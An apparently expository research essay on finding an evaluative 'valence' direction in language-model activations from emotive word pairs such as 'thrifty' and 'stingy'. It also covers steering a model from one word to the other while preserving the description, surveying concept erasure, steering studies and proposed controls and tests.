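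Even "estate tax" and "death tax" suggest different facts. The linguist Deborah Tannen (2003), in *Let Them Eat Words*, notes that an "estate" sounds like a large amount of money, and that the tax had applied to only the largest 2% of estates. "Death tax" suggests that everybody pays, because everybody dies. Luntz chose phrases for their effect on voters, and changing who voters think pays a tax can change their opinion of it. The difference vector for this pair could therefore still contain some descriptive information about who pays.

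However, a voter who wrongly thinks that every family pays the "death tax" is still talking about the estate tax, because the law determines what the phrase refers to. "Death tax" and "estate tax" can therefore suggest different facts and still have the same denotation. But if "firm" and "obstinate" imply different things about a person's reasons, they apply to different people, so their denotations differ too.

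The labels would also be harder to get for traits. Labels like policy topics would be much too coarse, since "thrifty" and "extravagant" both come up in conversations about money. A researcher would need to label conduct, such as "refused four requests", without knowing whether the writer approved of it. This is a proposal, and collecting enough labels would be a lot of work.

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models the same political questions with different terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for seven models with publicly available weights, and in 4.2% for three closed models. The researchers warn that the terms are not always equivalent and may carry different assumptions, so the reversals may not come from connotation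 alone.

### Later attempts at separation

Later researchers have had trouble removing a property completely without damaging the rest. Xiao and colleagues split each word vector into a part for general meaning and a single number for party, again with adversarial training. A classifier given only the supposedly neutral part still identified a politician's party 81% of the time, compared with 90% without the adversarial training. Forcing this part to be neutral also made it harder to preserve accurate meanings.

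*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains why this can happen. If Republicans talk about taxes more often than Democrats do, a party classifier may use the subject of taxes as a clue, and a map trained to defeat that classifier may remove information about taxes. Kumar and colleagues prove that a classifier can rely on such clues even when the property it is meant to detect would be enough for perfect accuracy. Their proofs cover simpler classifiers than Webson's, but in their experiments adversarial removal also left much of the unwanted information behind.

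The same could happen with traits. If writers usually use disapproving words for people who ignore good advice, a classifier for disapproval may learn to detect ignored advice. Training against that classifier would then remove part of the descriptive meaning of "obstinate".

A current language model also kept some partisan slant after an attempt to remove it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) used tweets from members of Congress to find a partisan direction in the activations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. With that direction removed, the model still completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy".

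Newer methods preserve more of the wanted information. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) measures how much useful information is lost as removal becomes more thorough. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, improved on that trade-off. They removed gender from a model's representations of short biographies until a classifier could guess it only about as well as chance. Another classifier could still identify the person's profession 74% of the time, compared with 56% to 61% for the earlier method.

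Their method has two parts. An encoder produces a version of the representation without the unwanted property, and a decoder rebuilds the original from that version plus a label for the property. The loss is again a sum:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × (dependence between the encoded version and the label)

λ sets the weight of removal relative to reconstruction. After training, a user can change the label before decoding. In principle, one could encode "stingy", change the label from "disapproving" to "approving", and decode the result. However, Simai and colleagues worked with properties such as gender and toxicity, not with trait words.

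They prove that this conversion is exact under ideal conditions, including that the property is statistically independent of everything else in the representation. If the rest of the content helps predict the property, no method can remove the property completely and preserve all of that content. In a simulation, small departures from independence did only a little damage.

The departure may be small for "dog" and "cur", but it is probably large for "firm" and "obstinate", because whether a person had good reasons to give way is part of the description and also predicts the evaluation. Changing only the label on "obstinate" should produce a word of praise for somebody who holds out against good reasons, and English may not have such a word.

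## Computing a valence direction from pairs in a language model

An experimenter who subtracts "obstinate" from "firm" in a language model has to choose a sentence, a position in it and a layer, none of which Word2Vec requires. These choices and the choice of pairs affect what the difference contains besides evaluation.

### The procedure

For emotive conjugations, the usual method would have six steps:

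1. *Frames.* Put both words of each pair into the same sentences, such as "My neighbour is firm" and "My neighbour is obstinate".
2. *Position.* Models split rarer words into pieces, or tokens. Read the activation at the adjective's last token, where the model has seen the whole word.
3. *Layer.* Choose one layer, usually near the middle of the model, and use it for every word.
4. *Difference.* Compute the difference vector for each pair, averaging over the frames if there are several.
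5. *Average.* Average the differences over all the pairs.
6. *Test.* Check whether the result also separates the words of new pairs.

For *N* pairs, the calculation is:

difference for pair *i* = activation(positive word *i*) − activation(negative word *i*)

valence direction = (difference 1 + difference 2 + … + difference *N*) / *N*

To test the direction, the experimenter projects each new word's activation onto it, which gives one number per word. "Brave" should score higher than "foolhardy". With 20 new pairs, a meaningless direction would order about 10 correctly, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

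This method has worked for sentiment in small models. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) put positive and negative adjectives into a short film review and compared five ways of computing a direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the simplest method, taking the average difference, gave almost the same direction as a trained classifier (cosine 0.99).

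One test of a direction exchanges only the part of the activations along it between a positive and a negative review. With new adjectives in the same template, exchanging the part along the average difference reversed the model's verdict on the film in 82% of cases, but in real film reviews it did so in only 17%. New words in the same template are therefore an easy test, and an experimenter should also try new templates.

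The directions transferred to real reviews best near the middle of the model. Early layers mostly reflect the word by itself. In "Don't doubt it", for example, GPT-2 small's activation for "doubt" is on the negative side after the first layer and on the positive side a few layers later. Interpreting "firm" also requires context, because the word has other meanings.

Tigges and colleagues found that models gather sentiment information at punctuation marks, and that removing the sentiment direction at commas alone reduced a model's above-chance accuracy in classifying reviews by 36%. The full stop after "obstinate" might therefore be as good a position for computing the valence direction as the word itself.

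With so many layers and positions to choose from, one will probably look good by luck. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes the sensible precaution of fixing the direction, layer, position and strength before looking at any test result.

### What averaging removes

Each difference vector has three parts:

difference for pair *i* = *e* + *s* + *rᵢ*

Here *e* is the evaluation, *s* is the residue that all pairs share, and *rᵢ* is the residue specific to pair *i*. For "thrifty" and "stingy", *rᵢ* might include disregard for others. Excess could be part of *s* if most disapproving words imply it.

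Suppose *e* has length 2, *s* has length 1 and each *rᵢ* has length 4, and that all of them are at right angles to each other. Averaging leaves *e* and *s* unchanged, but the average of *N* unrelated vectors of length 4 has length 4/√*N*:

| Pairs averaged | Evaluation | Shared residue | Pair-specific residue | Cosine with pure evaluation | Cosine with the average of as many new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
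| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| No limit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Using more than 64 pairs barely improves the direction, which still contains a shared residue half as long as the evaluation component. Repeating the calculation with 64 new pairs will give nearly the same vector, which an experimenter may mistake for pure evaluation. The repetition can't reveal the residue because the new pairs have it too.

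Measurements from real models closely resemble this example. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 221 everyday events, each with a good and a bad outcome, and wrote every version in four tones and for four audiences. In versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, they computed a direction from 155 of the events. Its median cosine with the average difference for 33 new events was between 0.95 and 0.98.

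The direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of a single difference (24% in the example above), so removing it left 83% to 91% of the length.

Du and colleagues could often tell from the leftover part whether the two texts were formal, casual, enthusiastic or restrained, so it wasn't random noise. The good and bad versions always had the same tone, so a simple additive effect of tone would have cancelled in the subtraction. The step from bad to good must therefore depend on the tone. Adding the leftover's tone components to Llama's activations also changed what the model wrote. Blind judges preferred the result as a match for the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, and the sentiment stayed as requested in 98.7% of outputs.

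If all the frames are formal, anything specific to formal approval will appear in every difference, and averaging won't remove it. So some frames should sound like a school report and others like gossip, and each frame should be used with both words of every pair.

Adding sentence frames doesn't replace adding word pairs. Averaging over a hundred sentences about firm and obstinate neighbours, aunts and managers removes whatever depends on the person described, but not the difference between having good reasons and ignoring them. That difference is part of what the two words mean, so it is present in every sentence, and averaging it out requires more pairs.

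### Contrasts in recent studies

Three studies show how researchers currently build such vectors. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) investigated where models process good and bad news. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) examined whether inducing a pleasant or unpleasant state in a model affects its later choices. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vector computed from text can also change the images a model produces.

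| Study | Contrast | Amount of text | Where they read the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Good news and a neutral version, such as being accepted for a PhD and receiving an email about it | 50 pairs | Last token, at a layer chosen by experiment |
| Berg and Kaiser | Passages about good states, such as relief, and bad states, such as dread | 224 passages of each type | Average over the passage, middle layer |
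| Zeng and colleagues | "a person is happy" and "a person is sad" | 100 pairs | Last token, at each layer |

All three contrasts change the facts along with the valence. For example, being accepted rather than rejected gives an applicant a place on the course. This suited the researchers, who wanted to study good and bad news or pleasant and unpleasant states, but emotive conjugations are meant to change the valence while keeping the facts the same.

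Venkatesh also used a bad version of each sentence, such as "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program today." The good and bad versions shared one neutral version, so Venkatesh could check whether the models were merely reacting to the topic. The score was how much more likely the next word was to be one like "congratulations" than one like "sorry". Good news scored above the neutral version and bad news scored below it in 69%, 80% and 85% of cases for the three models.

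Venkatesh compares these figures with a chance rate of 50%, which is too high. Two independent coin tosses would produce this pattern 25% of the time, and a model that responded only to the topic would hardly ever produce it, because it would move the same way for both versions. The models clearly distinguished good news from bad. However, most of the supposedly negative words were neutral, such as "okay", "noted" and "received", so the score may partly measure how enthusiastic the reply is.

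Venkatesh also found that good news had its largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the model, and bad news 14% to 27%. One explanation is that words such as "rejected" are easy to recognise without much context. If "pig-headed" is similarly easy to recognise and "firm" is not, a difference vector from an early layer could consist mostly of disapproval. An experimenter could check this by taking the activations for each word separately and subtracting those for a neutral account of the conduct.

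The direction was the average of good-news prompts minus neutral ones. In each of the three models, adding it moved at least 92% of 50 new neutral sentences towards the positive words. Venkatesh warns that the direction may be too closely fitted to the prompts used to compute it.

Berg and Kaiser used 224 good passages and 224 bad ones, without matching them one to one. A good passage might describe code that compiles on the first try, and a bad one a login page that keeps rejecting a password. With that many passages, differences in subject should mostly average out.

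They then found the ten directions along which the activations for 96 neutral passages varied most, and subtracted the valence vector's component along each of them. This removes remaining differences, such as a text's length or subject, as long as neutral text varies in the same way. It wouldn't remove "persisting despite good reasons", because that hardly comes up in neutral passages about everyday life. A version for emotive conjugations could instead use neutral accounts of conduct, in which people refuse good and bad advice and spend money on themselves and on others. But a model's activations for "she ignored good advice" might already contain disapproval, which the subtraction would also remove.

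The resulting vector affected choices between two meaningless "zones" in five of seven models. Directions for large and small, fast and slow, and indoor and outdoor were almost at right angles to it, with cosines no larger than 0.07, and had smaller effects in those five models. So the valence vector did more than disturb the models in a general way. But it tracks how pleasant a state is, which is different from approval. For example, calling a miser "stingy" expresses disapproval even if he is content.

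The sentences Zeng and colleagues used are the most like "she is firm" and "she is obstinate". The two sentences in a pair follow a fixed template and differ only in the last word, while the subject varies from pair to pair. If the two final words stay the same, though, the 100 pairs are again one word pair in 100 frames. This doesn't matter when the aim is to make a description happier, because the experimenter then wants exactly the difference between "happy" and "sad".

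Their results also show why a word's register matters. A vector computed from formal and colloquial language made people and rooms in the model's images look more formal, including the people's clothing. If words of praise are generally more formal than words of blame, a supposed valence direction could also capture formality, so steering from "stingy" to "thrifty" could make the man in an image better dressed.

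### One direction for many kinds of approval

Averaging over pairs makes sense only if the model represents approval of thrift and approval of firmness similarly. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, by Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), provides the best evidence on this. They asked whether 14 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, handle moral judgments differently from other judgments.

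They wrote pairs of short phrases that differed in one to three tokens. Five annotators, who didn't know what kind of pair each was supposed to be, rated 242 of them. A pair stayed in only if at least four annotators agreed on which version was better and on whether the standard was moral, some other norm or no norm at all. This left 227 pairs:

| Standard | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 80 | comforting / mocking a crying child |
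| Prudence | 37 | inspecting / forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | 22 | greeting / avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | 24 | trimming / hacking the hedges of a mansion |
| Evidence | 24 | verifying / trusting a surprising statistic |
| None, only description | 40 | the harvest after steady rain / severe drought |

In most of these pairs, the two members describe different actions, as in the other studies' contrasts. "Trimming" and "hacking" come closest to an emotive conjugation, since two neighbours might use them to describe the same work.

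The researchers put each phrase in a sentence that ended in "is morally" or just "is". They added up the probabilities of 14 approving words as the next word, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones. The difference between the two phrases' scores shows how strongly the model favors the better phrase.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible by testing attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and recorded how far the score moved. In an earlier search, they had picked out ten heads in each model that seemed specific to morality.

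On the new pairs, these heads were not specific to morality. They accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 when the sentence contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. Removing them reduced the models' preferences by roughly a fifth to a quarter for both groups.

The heads also contribute to the effect when nobody's conduct is good or bad. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads accounted for the same share of the effect on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. A model may therefore use much of the same machinery for "she behaved well" and "she was lucky", and a valence direction may not distinguish them either.

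Liga and colleagues also computed a direction from half of the pairs about conduct, by averaging the model's activations for the better phrases minus those for the worse ones. They then added the direction to the activations for the other half, at the last token and three quarters of the way through the layers. In all 14 models, this raised the scores for moral, other normative and purely descriptive pairs. Adding the direction at its original length typically raised a phrase's score by 70% to 150% of the gap between the better and worse phrases. Directions computed separately from moral pairs and from pairs about other norms had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94.

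This is encouraging for the averaging step. The directions for approval of kindness and approval of careful reasoning were close, even though these differ at least as much as approval of thrift and approval of firmness. But the researchers read the activations just before the model gave a verdict, at a fairly late layer. Some of the similarity may come from the model preparing to output "good", whatever the reason for approval. The directions for different traits could be further apart at a word like "firm" in the middle of a story, where no verdict comes next.

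Another part of the study is a warning about frames. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which are programs that break an activation down into a weighted sum of "features" from a large learned list. In an early search, they found many features that were active on moral prompts and inactive on neutral ones. The moral prompts ended in "is morally", though, and most of the neutral ones in "is typically". Swapping the last words in one small model gave these average activations:

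| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The supposed moral features mostly detected the word "morally". An experimenter with emotive conjugations could make the same mistake by writing "I admire her because she is firm" and "I can't stand her because she is obstinate". The difference between "I admire her" and "I can't stand her" would then account for most of the resulting vector.

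A subtraction can also pick up evaluation by accident. Liga and colleagues subtracted the average for other normative phrases from the average for moral ones. The resulting direction made the models more likely to call something a matter of morality, but in sentences without the word "morally", it also lowered their approval of every kind of phrase. The researchers attribute this to the negative tone of the moral content, which includes some serious harms. This is the reverse of descriptive residue, because the vector was meant to capture a description but also captured disapproval.

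### Controls for emotive conjugations

*AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or framing, so a vector computed from them may encode these differences instead of the intended one. Using emotive conjugations in a single frame avoids some of these differences. The controls below are proposals for handling the rest.

Using one sentence frame for both words gives them the same grammatical subject, and the choice of subject may not matter much. All of Berg and Kaiser's passages were in the first person, but in the three models they checked, their vector had about the same effect whether they applied it to the model's own visit to a zone or to somebody else's.

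Liga and colleagues found that in about a third of the moral pairs from their early search, the two versions had different numbers of tokens. This difference entirely explained why the pairs had appeared to divide into two types of processing. Their new pairs have equal token counts. That requirement is hard to meet with single adjectives, because it would exclude many compounds such as "pig-headed". Reading the activations at the last token and balancing the lengths across pairs is a reasonable compromise.

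The two words of a pair can differ in frequency, as long as the positive word isn't the more common one in most pairs. If 30 of 40 positive words are more common than their partners, dropping 20 of those 30 pairs would restore the balance. The same approach works for register.

"Firm" is mild praise and "pig-headed" is a strong insult, so going from "pig-headed" to "firm" lowers intensity as well as raising approval. Valence ratings such as Mohammad's can help find pairs whose words are about equally far from neutral. For pairs that are still unequal, an experimenter can compute an intensity vector, for example from "large" and "enormous" or "cold" and "freezing", and measure its cosine with the valence direction. Berg and Kaiser's comparison of "large" with "small" doesn't show whether the valence direction includes intensity, because those words differ in size, not in strength.

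If the cosine is far from zero, the experimenter can project the intensity vector out. With *u* as the intensity vector, rescaled to length 1, and *v* as the valence direction, the formula is:

corrected *v* = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

Suppose the first number in an activation measures approval and the second measures intensity. If "firm" is (1, 1) and "pig-headed" is (−1, 3), subtracting the second from the first gives (2, −2). Removing the component along the intensity direction, *u* = (0, 1), leaves (2, 0), a difference in approval only.

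The result depends heavily on the choice of intensity words. If "bad" is (−1, 1) and "terrible" is (−2, 2), the step from "bad" to "terrible" is (−1, 1), which points exactly opposite to the valence direction of (2, −2). Projecting that step out would leave (0, 0), removing the approval along with the intensity. Adding the step from "good" to "superb", (1, 1), solves this because the two steps sum to (0, 2). This isolates intensity using the same crossed design as the four-word sets.

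If human readers have found that the two words in a pair also differ in description, the experimenter can look for that difference in the valence direction. For "thrifty" and "stingy", one could write neutral sentences in which Ann spends £80 or £20 of her spare £100 on other people, compute the difference in the model's activations, and compare it with the valence direction. Models seem to represent who is affected by an action. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases such as driving off without fastening "your child's seatbelt" or "your own seatbelt". A classifier trained on their main pairs picked out the phrase about other people in about 90% of cases.

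A cosine near zero would be reassuring, but a large one would be harder to interpret because the model may approve of spending on others, and that approval is a form of evaluation.

**Agreement between pairs.** As a last control, the experimenter checks whether the individual differences point in roughly the same direction. Two single differences in the numerical example have a cosine of only 0.24, so low agreement doesn't mean the pairs have failed. For comparison, the experimenter can repeatedly swap the positive and negative labels in a random half of the pairs and recalculate the average cosine. The real labels should give a clearly higher value.

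The pairs left after dropping those that agree least may agree because they share a difference other than valence. A direction computed from selected pairs should be tested on new pairs. Liga and colleagues found that attention heads chosen and tested on the same pairs looked more specific to morality than they were.

A more informative check is to compute separate directions for different subjects, such as money, argument and danger. If the money and argument directions have a cosine of 0.5, the experimenter should compare it with the cosines from random splits of all the pairs into groups of the same size. In the numerical example, where the evaluation is identical in every pair, groups of four pairs give a cosine of 0.56, so 0.5 would be unremarkable. Groups of 64 give 0.95, so 0.5 would mean that the model represents approval of thrift and approval of firmness differently, or that the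 pairs about each subject share some difference other than evaluation.

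## Steering from one word of a pair to the other

A search in December 2026 found no published study that steers a language model with emotive conjugations, but researchers have steered models with other word pairs since at least *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). In one experiment from that paper, they subtracted a model's activation for "Hate" from its activation for "Love" and added five times the difference while the model continued the prompt "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are a liar" without steering and "you are the best person in my life" with it.

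Steering changed the sentence more than an emotive conjugation should. Calling an aunt thrifty instead of stingy doesn't change how she spends money, but the steered sentence no longer contains any reason to hate anybody.

The closest published method is *AutoLexSteer*, which researchers at the University of Melbourne released in September 2026. It makes a model write a chosen word in place of a related one, such as "bank" instead of "treasury".

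### Guessing a word from clues

The researchers compute the vector from a guessing game. They ask a model to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account", which suggest "bank", and from "money, finance, bonds, reserve", which suggest "treasury". Subtracting one activation from the other should cancel the shared clues, "money" and "finance", and leave the contrast between the distinguishing ones. Over many pairs of clue lists, the calculation is:

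steering vector = average of [activation(clues for "bank") − activation(clues for "treasury")]

steered activation = original activation + α × steering vector

α is the strength. Neither "bank" nor "treasury" appears in the lists, so the spelling, length and frequency of those words can't enter the vector directly. That is an advantage over subtracting the activation for "stingy" from the one for "thrifty".

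OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, with two or three shared clues and four or five distinguishing ones. Four filters then removed about three quarters of them:

1. A word check rejected lists that contained either word, a close synonym of it or a vague clue such as "thing". It also rejected pairs of lists with very different lengths.
2. GPT-4o checked that the shared clues fitted both words and that each list suggested the right one.
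3. A simple classifier tried to tell the model's activations for the two kinds of list apart. If it did badly, the researchers dropped the lists.
4. A last check removed near-duplicates.

The researchers tested 15 target nouns on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered Llama at layer 11 with α = 1.7 and Qwen at layer 8 with α = 1.3. In an appendix, however, Llama's best results come at layer 9 with α = 2.0, so anyone repeating the experiment should search for the best settings again.

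GPT-4o scored each continuation from 0 to 2 for how far it had moved towards the target word. Its judgments of success or failure matched the majority of three human raters on 87% of 200 continuations. The table gives the average scores for Llama. The last column is for a simpler vector, which the researchers made by subtracting one word's embedding from the other's. An embedding is the fixed list of numbers that represents a word before the model's layers take context into account.

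| Context | Example for steering from "treasury" to "bank" | Clue vector | Subtracted embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for the target word | "After comparing loan offers, they visited the" | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Calls for the source word | "The government moved public reserves to the" | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Calls for neither | "She booked a routine vaccine appointment at the local" | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The middle row matters most for emotive conjugations, because turning "stingy" into "thrifty" means steering in a context that fits the source word. In the top row, the context already favours the target. The clue vector's score of 0.66 is less than a "partial" success on average, but it is three times the score of the subtracted embeddings. The embeddings also damaged the text more. In one case, the steered text said the government was moving its reserves to the "bank of the river".

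The successful continuations changed the facts as well as the word. Given the prompt "After the crowd laughed, she felt sudden public", the unsteered model wrote that she felt shame in front of everyone. Steered from "shame" to "guilt", it wrote "guilt over what she had done". In the original, the crowd's laughter had embarrassed her, but in the new version she has done something wrong. The researchers wanted this kind of change and asked for "a genuine semantic shift toward the target concept" in their instructions to GPT-4o. A successful emotive conjugation would change the word but keep the facts the same.

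### Clue lists for "stingy" and "thrifty"

The method also rejects synonyms on purpose. It looks for source words in WordNet, a database that links English words by meaning, and GPT-4o rates whether each candidate is distinct enough from the target. The most useful candidates had a WordNet similarity to the target of about 0.4 on a scale up to 1. Above 0.7, the words were too close to give a usable contrast. Two words with exactly the same description would therefore fail, and a pair that passed would probably pass because the descriptions differ.

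Writing the lists by hand for "stingy" and "thrifty" shows why. These are invented examples in the same format:

| Clues | For "thrifty" | For "stingy" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | money, saving, spends little | money, saving, spends little |
| Distinguishing | budget, coupons, mending, leftovers | no tips, refuses loans, won't share, small portions |

The clues distinguish the two words well, but they are all descriptive. Steering with a vector built from these lists might change the behavior the model describes, so that a stingy man starts mending his socks and tipping waiters. The vector would then mainly capture the small descriptive difference between the words instead of the difference in attitude.

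An experimenter could instead use evaluative clues, such as "sensible, admirable, praised" for "thrifty" and "unpleasant, resented, mocked" for "stingy". The shared clues would cancel as before, but the difference would contain nothing about money. The same evaluative clues would work for "firm" and "obstinate", so the result would be a general valence direction. This might be a good way to compute one, because the shared clues keep the topic fixed and the trait words never appear. The experimenter should still check which word the model produces, since "money, saving, admirable" could lead to "prudent" as easily as "thrifty".

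AutoLexSteer also averaged the vectors from five source words to the same target, for example from "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund" to "bank". The score in source-word contexts rose from 0.66 to 0.79, and the averaged vector scored 0.59 on related words not used to compute it. The vectors from "stingy", "miserly" and "tight-fisted" to "thrifty" could be averaged in the same way. But all three disapproving words suggest meanness towards others, which "thrifty" does not, so the averaged vector would still contain that difference.

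### A scored test

The proposed test below measures whether steering keeps the description. It needs a context in which a model would write "stingy", although the conduct also fits "thrifty". Bentham's shopkeeper is useful here:

"Arthur earns £3,000 a month and spends £900 of it. The shopkeeper next door, who wishes Arthur would buy more, says that Arthur is"

The experimenter adds the general valence direction, computed from pairs that have nothing to do with money, and records the probabilities of three words of praise. "Thrifty" keeps the description, "generous" reverses it, and "kind" loses it. Each word's gain is:

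gain(word) = log(probability with steering) − log(probability without steering)

With natural logarithms, a gain of 0.69 means the probability has doubled. If the model splits a word into several tokens, the experimenter multiplies together the probabilities of each token given the ones before it.

All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Vector added | stingy | thrifty | generous | kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
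| None | 40% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| General valence direction | 10% | 20% | 4% | 8% |
| "Thrifty" minus "stingy" | 5% | 40% | 1% | 2% |
| Strongest of 50 random vectors | 36% | 6% | 1% | 2% |

The valence direction makes all three words of praise four times as likely, so each has a gain of 1.39. The steering worked even though "thrifty" gained no more than "generous", because "thrifty" is still five times as likely as "generous" and is now more likely than "stingy". The vector added approval without changing the description, which came from the context.

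A vector of pure approval should produce roughly equal gains. A model turns its final activation into a score for every word and computes the probabilities from those scores. Billa (2026) points out in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that the scores after steering are approximately the original scores plus the scores computed from the vector alone. By this approximation, the vector gives "thrifty" the same boost whatever the story says about Arthur. A larger gain for "thrifty" than for "generous" would suggest that the vector itself contains something about saving money.

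Experimenters should therefore report both the gains, which help show what the vector contains, and the final probabilities, which show whether the description is preserved after steering.

The vector for "thrifty" minus "stingy" does better in the example, with a gain of 2.08 for "thrifty" and none for the other two. This is expected of a pair's own difference, but it shows that the model can produce "thrifty" in this context, which is useful to know if the general direction fails.

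A second context guards against a vector that promotes "thrifty" everywhere:

"Arthur earns £3,000 a month and spends all of it, mostly on dinners for friends. His daughter, who hopes to inherit something, says that Arthur is"

Here the model should produce "extravagant" before steering and "generous" after the same valence direction is added. If the steered model produces "thrifty" in both contexts, the vector has overridden the description. The two contexts together use all four words of the money set. The experimenter would need dozens of contexts of each kind, including some about arguments and danger.

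If the general direction passes, with "thrifty" winning in the first kind of context and "generous" in the second, then the model can add approval taken from unrelated words to a description that the context supplies. That would be the best evidence so far for the subtraction argument. But "thrifty" and "generous" both suggest moderation, so the test could not rule out a direction that contains moderation as well as approval. It also would not show whether the pairs used to compute the direction had matching descriptions, because averaging could have removed their differences.

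If "generous" is more probable than "kind" in the shopkeeper's context, the direction probably contains something about giving or spending. If "kind" is more probable, approval may have outweighed the description, and a smaller multiple of the vector might fix that.

The general direction might also have no effect even though the pair's own difference works. The model would then resemble the students in Higgins and colleagues' experiment, who weren't swayed by likable words that didn't fit the person they were judging. In the model, approval of thrift might not be the same as approval of other things. But the cause could also be a technical mistake, such as adding the vector at the wrong layer.

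### Choosing the layer and the comparison vectors

Billa's results suggest that steering could well fail because it is applied at the wrong layer. The experiments used completions with one correct next word, such as "Paris is the capital of". On Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, steering these completions worked only at late layers and had little or no effect at the middle layer. Yet AutoLexSteer's best layer for Llama was about a third of the way through the model.

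Billa also offers a way to predict which layers will work. An experimenter applies the model's final step, which converts activations into words, to the activations at an earlier layer and measures how often the correct word ranks first. Across 24 sets of completions with two possible answers each, the best accuracy at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91, depending on the model. Accuracy was about 0.7 for continents, where steering worked well, and below 0.05 for odd and even numbers, where it hardly worked. The same check could show at which layer "stingy" first becomes the top-ranked word in the story about Arthur.

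However, a vector that lines up with the output vocabulary may only make approving words more likely. It could raise the probability of "thrifty" without changing anything else the model would say about Arthur. The scored test can't detect this because it only measures the next word.

All the vectors should have the same length, since a longer vector will usually have a larger effect. But this puts the pair's own difference at a disadvantage. If "thrifty" minus "stingy" resembles the single differences that Du and colleagues measured, it contains only about half as much approval as the general direction at equal length. A second comparison in which both vectors contain the same amount of approval would also be useful, even though the pair's difference would then be about twice as long.

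Random vectors show how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) compared a valence direction with 50 random ones in two small Qwen models. They computed the valence direction from Reddit comments that express four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions. They measured how far each vector moved the model's preference for calling a text "positive" rather than "negative". For each vector, they took half the difference between the results of adding and subtracting it, which cancels any effect common to both.

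The valence direction had a weaker effect than the strongest random direction in every test. For tweets in the larger model, at the highest strength, it moved the preference by 0.28, while the random directions had a median effect of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.59. When the researchers removed the main pattern of variation in neutral text from the valence direction, its effect rose to 1.21, about twice the random maximum. The original direction had evidently pointed largely along something that varies in all text, emotional or not. Researchers working with emotive conjugations should therefore try removing this pattern before concluding that a valence direction doesn't work.

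If a valence direction had no special effect, it would have about a 2% chance of beating all 50 random vectors, so beating them all is reasonable evidence of an effect. But random vectors are easy to beat. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found that they changed scores for a model's behaviour by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while a typical side effect of a meaningful vector was 0.20 or more. A harder comparison would use vectors with other meanings, such as formal minus casual. If the formality vector also turned "stingy" into "thrifty", the result would have little to do with approval.

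### Asking the model about the person

To find out whether the description lasts beyond the next word, an experimenter can ask the model factual questions about Arthur before and after steering. The benchmark *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to score the answers. It tests whether researchers can change one fact that a model associates with something without changing the others.

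In their example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers replace the part of the activation that they think represents the continent with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If they have found the right part, the model answers "Asia". They then make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", and the answer should still be "French". This gives two scores:

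Cause = share of the targeted answers that change as intended

Iso = share of the other answers that stay the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

On Llama2-7B, the best method tested had a combined score of 60% on new items (such as cities it had not seen) and 66% on new sentences. These scores are not far above the 50% that a method that changed nothing would get, with a Cause score of 0 and a perfect Iso score. It is therefore better to report the two scores separately. Later benchmarks still give the two equal weight. *SAEBench* (2025) averages the scores, and in *MIB* (2025) half of the questions are about the fact that should change.

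Huang and colleagues could separate a city's language from its continent, but none of the five methods trained on labelled examples could separate its language from its country. This is understandable, because people in a city that moved to Japan probably would speak Japanese. "Firm" and "obstinate" may have the same problem. If a model is steered to approve of somebody's refusal to give way, it could reasonably infer that the person had good reasons.

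For Arthur, the questions could look like this:

| Question | Intended result of steering |
|---|---|
| Does the shopkeeper approve of how Arthur handles money? | Changes from no to yes |
| Does Arthur spend more than half of what he earns? | Stays no |
| Does Arthur have money left at the end of the month? | Stays yes |
| If Arthur found £100, how much would he give away? | Stays about the same |

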